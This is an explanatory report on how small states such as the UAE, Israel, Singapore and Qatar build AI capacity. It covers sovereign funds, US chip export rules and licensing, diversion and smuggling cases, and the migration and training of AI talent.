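A large sovereign wealth fund gives leaders the option to spend heavily on AI, but only some of them take it. Norway has a $2 trillion fund for 5.6 million people, yet it has a smaller position in AI than the UAE. Norway's rules require the fund to invest abroad and bar it from nearly all unlisted companies. It owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, as many pension funds do, but it couldn't have bought into OpenAI in 2024 or paid for an AI campus at home. Kuwait has done little at home, although its fund has fewer restrictions. Singapore has two large funds that are free to buy AI companies, but its government chose to ration data centers.

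Israel has no comparable fund. Private investors put $18.5 billion into its AI companies from 2013 to 2025, which was enough to build a strong industry because a start-up's main expense is usually its engineers. But the same sum would pay for only half of Stargate UAE's one gigawatt of capacity. Israel has relied on two foreign companies, Nvidia and Nebius, for its large computers. Sovereign wealth therefore helps explain why the Gulf can plan such large data centers but explains very little about Israel.

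### Mistakes, oil and falling share prices

AI companies like how quickly Gulf funds invest, but that speed also makes it easier to lose a lot of money. In 2017 the PIF committed $45 billion to the Vision Fund, a technology fund run by Japan's SoftBank, and Mubadala added $15 billion. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has said he won the Saudi money in a 45-minute meeting. The Vision Fund lost billions on the office-rental company WeWork. It also sold all its Nvidia shares in 2019, missing almost all of the rise in their price. A slower committee might have made the same mistakes, but probably with less money.

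A less obvious danger is that new savings dry up. Before the war, the IMF expected the UAE's government to run surpluses totaling $158 billion over five years, according to Alexander. At Epoch's price, that would pay for the 4 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus that are still only planned. The war makes the forecast obsolete, but not necessarily too high. Alexander points out that a lasting rise in oil prices could leave some Gulf states better off. Qatar is more exposed than the UAE because the war directly disrupted its oil and gas sector.

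If the UAE instead ran a deficit of 5 percent of GDP, or $33 billion a year, a 5 percent return would earn ADIA and Mubadala about $75 billion together, enough to cover the deficit and pay for a gigawatt of AI compute. But if markets fell by 20 percent in a year, the funds would lose $300 billion, and their managers might have trouble justifying another bet on AI.

ADIA could easily survive a fall in AI shares alone. Alexander estimates that its holdings in the seven largest American technology companies could exceed $50 billion, and losing half of that would make ADIA about 2 percent poorer. MGX would suffer much more, because it was created to invest in AI. It raised close to $50 billion in 2026, according to Stanciuc, and may find the next $50 billion harder to raise if its existing stakes are losing value. A fund with cash could also benefit by buying shares at lower prices, and MGX did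 invest in OpenAI after the price came down.

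## Why does the United States let small states import its AI chips, and on what terms?

Abu Dhabi's funds need the American government's approval to install Nvidia's best chips at home. Nearly all leading AI chips outside China are American designs, and American export law covers them wherever they are made. A Taiwanese plant may make an Nvidia chip and a Mexican plant may build it into a server that never enters the United States. Selling that server to Abu Dhabi can still require an American license, because its makers used American technology.

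The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and issues the licenses. It sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries about which the United States has missile concerns, including most of the Middle East. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain partners, with better terms for those in A:5.

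### How the rules reached the Gulf

The United States restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to countries in Country Group D:4 and some other groups, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. The rule took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were in D:4, so sales to buyers there now required licenses. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6. Singapore was in A:6 and not in D:4.

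In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have covered the whole world. It aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions have large clusters (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025). Eighteen close allies, including Belgium, Sweden and Germany, could import almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo could import almost nothing. Israel, Singapore, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were in a middle tier, which capped each country's imports through 2027.

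BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives its TPP, about 15,800, so the cap of 790 million TPP allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. That is a fifth of what the first two buildings of Stargate UAE should hold. A company with special approval could have gone up to about 320,000 H100s, enough for those buildings but not for the full gigawatt.

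American exporters would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. Singapore and Israel gained the most, because without the rule their buyers needed no license. The Gulf states still needed licenses under a 2023 rule, so they had to negotiate.

### What the UAE gave and what it got

G42 made its first concession before Trump returned to office. It removed its equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). Microsoft gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

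The partnership of May 2025 was much larger. It provided for the Abu Dhabi campus and allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. In return, the UAE promised to guard the chips against diversion and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. Matching the campus's full 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion at Epoch's price for Abu Dhabi, if the UAE also paid for the chips. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is nearly as much as ADIA and Mubadala together own, so the figure presumably includes private money and reinvested profits.

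The licenses came slowly, and in October 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. That approval followed an Emirati promise of reciprocal investment. G42 was not approved until November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced equal allowances for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for both. These two approvals followed Washington's AI partnership agreements with each government.

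| Date | Recipient | Approved | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,500 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 18,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | up to 35,000 GB300s | 87,500 |
| November 2025 | Humain | up to 35,000 GB300s | 87,500 |

The first two rows come from Microsoft, which said it had already accumulated the Biden-era chips in the UAE. Even if Microsoft had installed all the others by the end of 2025, its chips and those in the Abu Dhabi government cloud would have totaled about 35,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 84,000 predicted from the UAE's share of world GDP.

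G42's allowance was also small compared with its plans. Epoch estimates that it would fill about a third of the first two buildings. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), written partly by the team behind the Carnegie data center model, estimates half. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

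G42 agreed to let American officials monitor how its computing clusters are used. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company would build a "common operating picture", a system that lets Washington check whether anyone is using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. By April G42 was running a secure "Regulated Technology Environment" but was still exploring the shared monitoring system with American partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

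Then the war with Iran brought the two governments closer. On July 10, BIS moved the UAE to group A:5, which includes many NATO members. The Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The change let Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud unit Core42 and eight American companies import AI chips without a license or a numerical limit.

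For G42 and Core42, this permission lasts only 270 days, until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US-headquartered companies or apply again, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. G42 declined to comment. The UAE may therefore have to choose between majority ownership of its national AI company and easy access to the chips it needs.

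### Diversion through Singapore and Malaysia

A buyer that is allowed to import chips can pass them on to one that is not. Nvidia's large billings in Singapore drew suspicion to the country. In February 2025, Singaporean prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. The case involved $390 million of servers, some of which went on to Malaysia. If a server with eight H100s cost $300,000, that sum would buy about 10,000 chips.

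The men are charged with fraud against the suppliers, so the court could convict them without finding that any chip reached China. Singapore has no legal duty to enforce American export controls. The court repeatedly adjourned the case during 2025 while police investigated.

American prosecutors can charge people with the export itself. In November 2025 they accused four people in Florida of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a supposed real estate company as cover. According to the indictment, 400 A100s got through before investigators stopped two further shipments. Those chips are equivalent to only about 120 H100s. In a separate case in Texas, a businessman pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme that involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

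A much larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware for data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials have looked into whether it helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it found no evidence of diversion. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records to find out whether officials had mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

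Malaysia has required a permit for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from using the chips inside Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS tried to address part of that problem by confirming that its license requirements for advanced chips cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

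Renting the chips remained legal. BIS had decided in 2009 that access to computing power over a network wasn't an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Johor.

### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026, and formally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations. Sellers now need a license for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another D:5 country. Owners also need a license if they later start renting to such customers.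 Data centers that already rent to them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

The threshold is 12 million TPP for one data center or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40 percent efficiency, 760 H100s would need about seven and a half months for the training run that took 10,000 of them 17 days in the earlier example. A Chinese company could still do serious work below the threshold but couldn't train a current frontier model in a useful time. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

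The same rule added a license requirement for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The table shows the current status of the four small states and Saudi Arabia.

| State | License for advanced AI chips | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | required | government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027 |
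| Qatar | required | no company list like the UAE's |
| Saudi Arabia | required | no company list like the UAE's |
| Singapore | required since November 19, 2026 | American companies and their subsidiaries, if the exporter files reports |
| Israel | not required for ordinary buyers | not applicable |

The controls on Chinese-owned companies apply in all five. The eight American companies on the UAE list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption for Emirati government agencies covers the armed forces but not state-owned companies. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out that MGX can expect a favorable review but still needs licenses. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security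 adviser.

Just Security warned in July that the UAE's upgrade would make Chinese remote access easier, because BIS had written the limits on such access into licenses that G42 no longer needed. The November rule largely addresses this concern because it is one of the end-use controls that still bind approved companies. G42 would need a license to rent Chinese customers more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Enforcing the rule depends on G42 knowing who its customers are, including any that use a company in a third country to hide their identity.

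### Is it a good bargain for the United States?

Supporters of the sales assume that the Gulf will build AI data centers with or without American chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that refusing to sell to the Gulf would push it toward China. If Emirati engineers, companies and ministries build everything on Nvidia hardware, they will find it expensive to switch to Huawei later. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the wider policy "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent for later deals.

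The threat from Huawei was weak when Sacks invoked it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. China couldn't have supplied a partner that expected 500,000 better chips a year from Nvidia. Sacks's argument will strengthen if Huawei's production grows, and customers who already use American chips would then be valuable to Washington.

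American companies also want the Gulf's money and electricity. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, praised the July decision because it keeps an ally "within our technology ecosystem", The Edge Singapore reported. G42 has been one of Cerebras's largest customers, so he had a commercial reason to welcome the decision.

The State Department has tried to turn such relationships into a coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to coordinate AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. All four small states have signed its declaration, Israel and Singapore that month and Qatar and the UAE in January 2026. Membership doesn't guarantee a supply of chips, however. Qatar still needs licenses, and Singapore became subject to a new requirement eleven months after it signed. Helberg has suggested extending G42's monitoring system to the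 whole coalition, which would make membership more demanding.

Opponents worry most about China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the UAE had long been a hub for illicit shipments to China and the Middle East. She added that, unlike every other country in A:5, it belongs to none of the international export control groups. Her letter cites press reports that Commerce staff had warned against the upgrade and that American intelligence had intercepted messages about a Chinese plan to obtain American technology through G42. House members complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) that the department had shown no evidence that the risk had fallen.

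In February, Helberg responded to similar concerns by saying that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Sacks argued that smuggling was easy to detect because modern AI servers are far too large to carry off unnoticed. Nvidia sells most GB300s in racks of 72 that weigh more than a ton. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. Counting racks is a good way to detect stolen chips, but it would not detect remote access or the theft of a model's parameters, because neither requires moving the hardware.

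Selling chips abroad could also leave fewer for American developers. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) quotes the objection that the sales worsen a severe chip shortage and slow American AI. The November 2025 approvals were too small to affect supply much, since G42's share equals about half a percent of world compute at the end of that year. The full 500,000 chips a year would be 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or almost 4 percent of what the world probably added in 2026. American companies would still use many of these chips, but the chips would be within range of Iranian missiles.

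Others object to strengthening undemocratic governments, as Amodei did before Anthropic took Gulf money. The July rule makes this objection more concrete by letting the Emirati armed forces import AI chips without a license. BIS argues that a better-equipped Emirati military supports American interests in the region.

The best criticism of the July decision seems to be Just Security's, that Washington asked for so little. Just Security found no visible new Emirati commitments on security, China or Russia, apart from the reported promise to make G42 American. Even a good partner can give more in return for access than the UAE did that month. But because G42's approval is short-lived, Washington will have a chance to ask for more in April.

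### The Emirati stake in a Trump family company

Four days before Trump's inauguration, Emirati investors put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, in return for a 49 percent stake, according to a staff report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, backed the purchase. According to the report, at least ten policy actions since then have benefited the UAE. Warren said in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that Trump had made $263 million from the deal. She and other Democrats also introduced a US Senate resolution, *S. Res. 598* (2026), calling for the chip approvals to be reversed.

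Trump said in February 2026 that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled such matters. A spokesman for World Liberty Financial denied any connection with chips. Helberg also denied one, and argued that the UAE got nothing it would otherwise have been refused, because the administration wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct against any party.

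The timing is consistent with the accusation but doesn't prove it. Humain received the same number of chips on the same day as G42 without any known stake in World Liberty Financial, which suggests that the approval didn't depend on the purchase. But the comparison is weak because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had invested $2 billion with Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. In July 2026 only the UAE got the upgrade, which could be explained by its support in the war, the World Liberty investment, or both. Even if nobody traded chips for money, the overlap makes it easier for a later administration to attack and reverse the approvals.

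### What Washington could withhold from a finished site

Chips already running in Abu Dhabi would keep running if Washington ended its approvals. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. But American export rules also cover software and technology for the chips, so a tougher policy could cut off updates, technical help and replacement parts. G42 would need permission to pass chips to a local company not on the approved list. The US government could also tell OpenAI and other American tenants to leave, which would remove most of the site's expected customers.

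Countries as well as companies face penalties. BIS warned in November that it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or move them to a less favorable country group. A small state that has spent billions on buildings and power plants for American chips would find this threat hard to ignore, because it couldn't easily fill the buildings with anything else.

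The United States' leverage also grows with time, because installed compute quickly loses its relative value. If the first two buildings were full at the end of 2026 and got no new chips after that, their share of world compute would fall from 0.5% to 0.05% by the end of 2028 at the recent pace of growth, even if every chip still worked.

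## Where do the researchers and engineers come from?

The UAE has recruited most of its AI specialists from abroad, Israel has trained most of its own, and Singapore does both. An engineer needs only a job offer and a visa to move to Abu Dhabi, while American export controls can keep a chip out for years.

Three datasets allow a comparison. Zeki Data, a company whose figures Stanford HAI publishes, looks for people with visible AI output, such as papers, patents and models. LinkedIn counts members whose profiles list AI skills or jobs. *Talent in, Talent out*, a study by Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni for the European think tank interface, identified 1.6 million AI professionals in profiles and job postings that Revelio Labs collects.

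| Country | Authors and inventors (Zeki) | The same, per 100,000 residents | AI share of LinkedIn members | AI professionals per 1,000 residents (Pal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | 1.3% | 3.3 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 109.5 | 1.8% | 6.9 |
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | about 0.9% | no figure |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58.1 | 1.2% | 1.4 |
| Israel | 5,190 | 52.0 | 2.1% | 3.1 |
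| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 28.4 | about 0.7% | no figure |

Singapore ranks first or second in every column that adjusts for a country's size. Israel has the highest AI share of LinkedIn members but fewer authors and inventors per head than the United States, probably because many of its specialists work for start-ups or the military and publish little. The UAE has less than half as many authors and inventors per head as the United States, but the AI share of its LinkedIn members rose by 121 percent from 2019 to 2025, the fastest increase of any country in the data. Qatar is missing from the table, but Pal and colleagues include it among their 84 countries, which means they found at least 1,000 AI professionals there.

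The counts depend heavily on the definition. Zeki counts 6,600 people in Singapore, while the rate in the last column implies about 42,000. The government's target of 15,000 is between the two. Most people in the broader count don't build AI systems. In Germany, for which Pal and colleagues give a breakdown, about 17,000 of the 117,000 are AI researchers and engineers, and the others are mainly software and data professionals.

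Pal and colleagues used a language model to sort the profiles, and its labels matched human judgment in 80 of 100 test cases. Errors of that size can inflate a small category. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people are true AI researchers and engineers. If the model correctly labels 80 percent of them and wrongly adds 10 percent of the other 850, the count will be 205, over a third too high. Comparisons between countries are more reliable than the totals, as long as the model's errors are similar across countries.

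### How many people move?

Stanford HAI gives the UAE a net inflow of 4.40 AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. Only Luxembourg had a higher rate, at 5.23. Singapore was at 1.36 and the United States at 1.22. To turn a rate into people, we need the number of members, which is roughly 9 million in the UAE and 240 million in the United States:

UAE: 4.40 × 9,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4,000 people

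United States: 1.22 × 240,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 29,000 people

The United States still gained about seven times as many AI specialists as the UAE. Luxembourg, with around half a million members, gained fewer than 300. The UAE's figure is uncertain, because another chart in the same report puts its 2025 rate at 6.52, which would mean a gain of almost 6,000 people.

Nine million LinkedIn members is also suspiciously high for a country of 11.5 million people, many of them children or construction workers. Some of the accounts must be inactive or belong to people who have left. This can inflate estimates of net migration, because newcomers have a reason to update their profiles when they start a job, and some leavers never do. If 10,000 specialists arrive and 8,000 leave, the true gain is 2,000, but if a quarter of the leavers still list Dubai as their home, LinkedIn shows a gain of 4,000.

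The share of AI talent can also rise without anyone moving. Pal and colleagues report that 80 times as many LinkedIn members in the UAE added AI skills to their profiles in 2025 as in 2016. The One Million Prompters training program aims to teach AI basics to a million people by 2027. People who finish such a course and list a new skill can add to the count.

The consulting firm BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) uses an even wider definition. A person needs only one listed skill to qualify, and the list includes Hadoop and MapReduce, which are roughly 20-year-old tools for processing large datasets. BCG counts 315,000 people with such skills who moved between countries in 2025. Britain received about 7 percent of them and the UAE was close behind, so the UAE probably had between 15,000 and 20,000 arrivals. This estimate is far above the LinkedIn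 figure, partly because it doesn't subtract departures.

Many highly skilled workers leave the UAE. The country attracted nearly 194,000 highly skilled workers of all kinds in 2025, according to BCG. Saudi Arabia had the best ratio of arrivals to departures of any major destination, at 2.6 to 1. If the UAE's ratio was no better, roughly 75,000 or more left that year.

### The UAE hires abroad

An ordinary Emirati work visa depends on the employer, so foreigners who lose their jobs usually have to find new ones or leave within months. Since 2019 the government has offered a "golden visa", which now lasts ten years and doesn't require an employer. Scientists, top graduates and professionals who earn at least 30,000 dirhams (about $8,200) a month can qualify. The visa makes it easier to change jobs, start a company or bring a family. It doesn't lead to citizenship, which the UAE rarely grants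 to foreigners.

The UAE has no personal income tax. An engineer earning $200,000 in California keeps about $135,000 after taxes, so an employer in Abu Dhabi can match that take-home pay with a much lower salary. The advantage is smaller for Americans because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and exempts only about the first $130,000 of foreign pay.

For engineers from India, the salary matters more than the tax. The state of Karnataka, home to Bengaluru, advertises a median salary of $12,000 for software professionals, while the American median is $131,450. Even an Emirati salary at half the American level would be more than five times Karnataka's median.

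In September 2025, 33.4 percent of the UAE's AI professionals had taken their first degree in India, up from 28.2 percent in April 2024, according to Pal and colleagues. Indians make up more than a third of all UAE residents, so this share is about what one would expect from general migration. Pal and colleagues infer origin from the country of the first degree, which works well for India because it has very few foreign students, but less well for the children of Indian families in Dubai, who may study in either country.

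Abu Dhabi has also set up institutions to attract researchers, who need laboratories and colleagues as well as pay. The best known is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded graduate school that the emirate founded in 2019. Its president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University, and it hired most of its professors from universities abroad. Most students are foreign too, and scholarships cover their tuition and living costs.

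MBZUAI says most of its graduates stay in the UAE. Its early classes had about 50 to 100 graduates each, so even if everyone stayed, a class would add at most about 100 people to a country that gains thousands of AI specialists a year from abroad. The university therefore adds little to the size of the workforce, though it could matter a good deal for research.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research center founded in 2020, hires scientists directly. It gives them salaries and computing power without requiring them to win grants or teach. A government can build up such an institute in two or three years, whereas a school system takes a generation to improve. But the government has to keep paying, because foreign scientists can leave when their contracts end.

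### Singapore does both

Singapore's two largest universities, the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, train many local engineers and bring in foreign ones. Foreign students who accept a government tuition grant must work in Singapore for three years after graduation. By the end of those three years, many have careers, friends or partners in the country.

Foreign professionals normally need an Employment Pass, which in 2025 required a salary of at least S$5,600 (about US$4,300) a month, and more for older applicants. Most applicants also need 40 points under a system called COMPASS:

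| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Salary compared with local professionals in the same sector | 0, 10 or 20 |
| Qualifications | 0, 10 or 20 |
| How few of the firm's professionals share the applicant's nationality | 0, 10 or 20 |
| Share of local people among the firm's professionals | 0, 10 or 20 |
| Bonus for an occupation with a shortage | up to 20 |

An applicant with a good salary and an ordinary degree earns 10 points for each. If the employer has few local professionals and 30 percent of its professional staff share the applicant's nationality, the next two criteria add nothing. An accountant would then fail with 20 points, while an AI engineer would pass because that job is on the shortage list, which adds another 20. The system admits AI specialists fairly easily while giving firms a reason to hire locally.

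People who earn at least S$30,000 a month can get a different permit, which lasts five years and doesn't depend on one employer.

Regional offices provide many of the jobs. Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, employ engineers in Singapore, and an office that serves all of Southeast Asia can be much larger than the local market would justify. Similarly, Abu Dhabi's data centers serve foreign users.

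The government also trains residents. AI Singapore, a national program launched in 2017, runs apprenticeships in which trainees work on real projects for companies. Pal and colleagues attribute Singapore's lead partly to such investment and note that more than half a million people used national training credits in both 2024 and 2025. The credits pay for all sorts of courses, however, so this is weak evidence about AI. The 42,000 AI professionals are too few for mass training to be the main explanation. The density of foreign companies and strong universities seems to explain more.

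In April 2024, 15.3 percent of Singapore's AI professionals had trained at Chinese universities. By September 2025, the share had fallen to 10.8 percent. It also fell in France and the United States, so the cause is probably in China, which has been trying to bring its scientists home. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean people left, because other groups may have grown faster.

### Israel trains its own

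High-tech companies employ about 400,000 people in Israel, or 11.4 percent of all workers, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength with Increase in GDP* (2026). Most of them don't work on AI, but AI companies recruit from this pool. *The Composition of Human Capital and the Wage Premium* (Brand, DeMalach and Peterfreund, 2025), a Bank of Israel study, found that high-tech's share of employment is unusually high for a developed country. It also found an unusually large skills gap between high-tech workers and everyone else, so Israel's strength comes from a fairly narrow part of its population.

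The usual route into Israeli high-tech starts at school, where pupils can take mathematics at three levels. *High-Tech as a Driver for Intergenerational Mobility in Israel* (Flug, Margalit and colleagues, 2024) followed about half a million people and found that the step to the highest level had the strongest link with later high-tech work. After school, most Jewish Israelis serve in the military, some of them in technology units such as Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyzes communications. Many then take a degree and go to work for a start-up or a foreign company.

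Foreign companies pay for much of this work. Israel hosted 511 multinationals in 2025, 35 of them new that year, and foreign sources provided 47 percent of business spending on research and development. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 9 percent.

Such a center can start with an acquisition. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that lets thousands of chips exchange results quickly. Nvidia kept the engineers in Israel, expanded around them to about 5,000 employees, and has planned a new campus for up to 10,000. It came to Israel because the engineers were already there, whereas the UAE had to attract people from abroad.

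A foreign-owned center lets local engineers work at the frontier without moving abroad, and some later leave to found companies. But the patents and profits may belong to an American parent company, and start-ups have to compete with Nvidia's salaries.

### Do the military units create the advantage?

The best-known numbers concern Talpiot, an Israeli program that selects a few dozen exceptional teenagers a year. They study physics, mathematics or computer science at the Hebrew University and then do military research. Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford University traced graduates' careers over about 50 years. According to Globes' *Study*, about 3 percent founded a company worth more than $1 billion, compared with 0.6 percent of graduates from Stanford's MBA program. Talpiot graduates founded about a tenth of all such companies in Israel.

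These figures can't tell us how much the program itself contributed:

difference in success = effect of the program + difference that would have existed anyway

Talpiot picks some of Israel's most gifted 17-year-olds, many of whom would have done well without it. Stanford business students are a poor comparison because they are older and were chosen for other reasons. A better test would compare teenagers who narrowly got into Talpiot with those who narrowly missed. The two groups would have nearly the same ability, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. No such test seems to be public. Swed and Butler argue that the army shapes future technology workers by socializing them, but they also note that there is little scholarly research on the link.

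Israel drafts men from its Druze minority but not most other Arab men. A comparison based on this rule suggests that ordinary military service raises Druze men's wages by 23 percent. Better skills don't seem to explain the gain, and contacts are a more likely reason. If so, service may partly determine who gets good jobs while adding fewer engineers to the country than the wage gain would suggest.

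Flug and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Among people from the poorest quarter of families, a Jewish Israeli was five times as likely to enter high-tech as an Arab Israeli with the same background and education. Few Arab Israelis serve in the military, so they miss both the training and the contacts. But discrimination, language and distance from Tel Aviv could produce the same gap, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

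Education seems more likely than army service to be a general requirement. Hashai, Sumkin and Nir (2022) found in *What are the Necessary Skills for High-Tech Workers* that 85 to 90 percent of high-tech employees had a degree. Only 9 percent of pupils finished school with top-level mathematics and English plus physics or computer science, the combination most closely linked to research and development jobs. As with army service, selection complicates this link, because able pupils choose harder courses.

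Israel may be unusual in that its army searches a whole generation for technical talent and gives 19-year-olds difficult engineering work. This plausibly helps produce researchers and engineers, but nobody has shown how much. Conscription alone can't explain Israel's supply of them, because Singapore, Qatar and the UAE also draft young men.

### Will they stay?

In 2025, 90,922 Israelis left the country for at least three months, according to Tel Aviv University's *Emigration from Israel Remains at Record Levels, New TAU Study Finds* (2026). The number was similar in 2023 and 2024 but averaged only about 60,000 a year from 2010 to 2019. The study uses three-month absences because data on longer ones would not be ready until 2027. The two measures have had a correlation of 0.96 in the past, so the study estimates that 45,000 to 50,000 of those who left in 2025 will stay away for at least a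 year.

The count covers all citizens and doesn't subtract people who arrived or returned. It excludes immigrants who had lived in Israel for less than three years, so that people who fled Russia or Ukraine and soon moved on don't distort it. Alex Weinreb, a demographer at the Taub Center, says in Globes' *Emigration from Israel remains at peak levels* (2026) that this filter may work less well for 2025. Immigrants who came in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, could by then have lived in Israel for three years.

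The Israel Innovation Authority's *2025 High-Tech Employment* (2025) reports that about 8,300 technology workers, or 2.1 percent of the high-tech workforce, left Israel for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024. i24NEWS's *Israeli high-tech faces mounting brain drain amid AI disruption and war strain* (2026) puts the rate since the war began at more than 800 a month, 70 percent above the earlier level, but names no source. That figure probably comes from the same data, since 8,300 people over ten months is 830 a month, so it is weak evidence about departures in 2026.

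If the 70 percent increase is right, about 490 technology workers a month left before the war. The additional 340 a month is about 4,000 a year, or 1 percent of the workforce. Departures eased somewhat in 2025, according to Calcalist's *The great high-tech shift*, although 35 percent of technology companies saw more requests to relocate at the end of the year.

The effect of emigration depends on who leaves as well as how many. Wrobel reports in *Emigration of doctors, engineers, other highly educated Israelis hits record high* that, according to an Israel Tax Authority study, emigrants used to earn about the average income before they left but now earn about 50 percent more than average. The study covers the whole economy, including doctors. For AI specialists, LinkedIn data show a net loss in 2025 of 1.01 per 10,000 members. Israel has roughly 3 million LinkedIn members, so it lost about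 300 of perhaps 63,000 AI specialists, or half a percent. New graduates could easily replace that many people, though perhaps not the most experienced ones.

A country can also lose technology jobs without losing the workers. Private Israeli technology companies had 69 percent of their employees in Israel in 2019 and 62 percent in March 2026. The number of research and development employees in Israel fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first decline in a decade. Dror Bin, then the outgoing head of the Israel Innovation Authority, blamed AI tools that let companies develop software with fewer people. Hiring abroad may also have contributed, so the decline isn't a reliable measure of brain drain.

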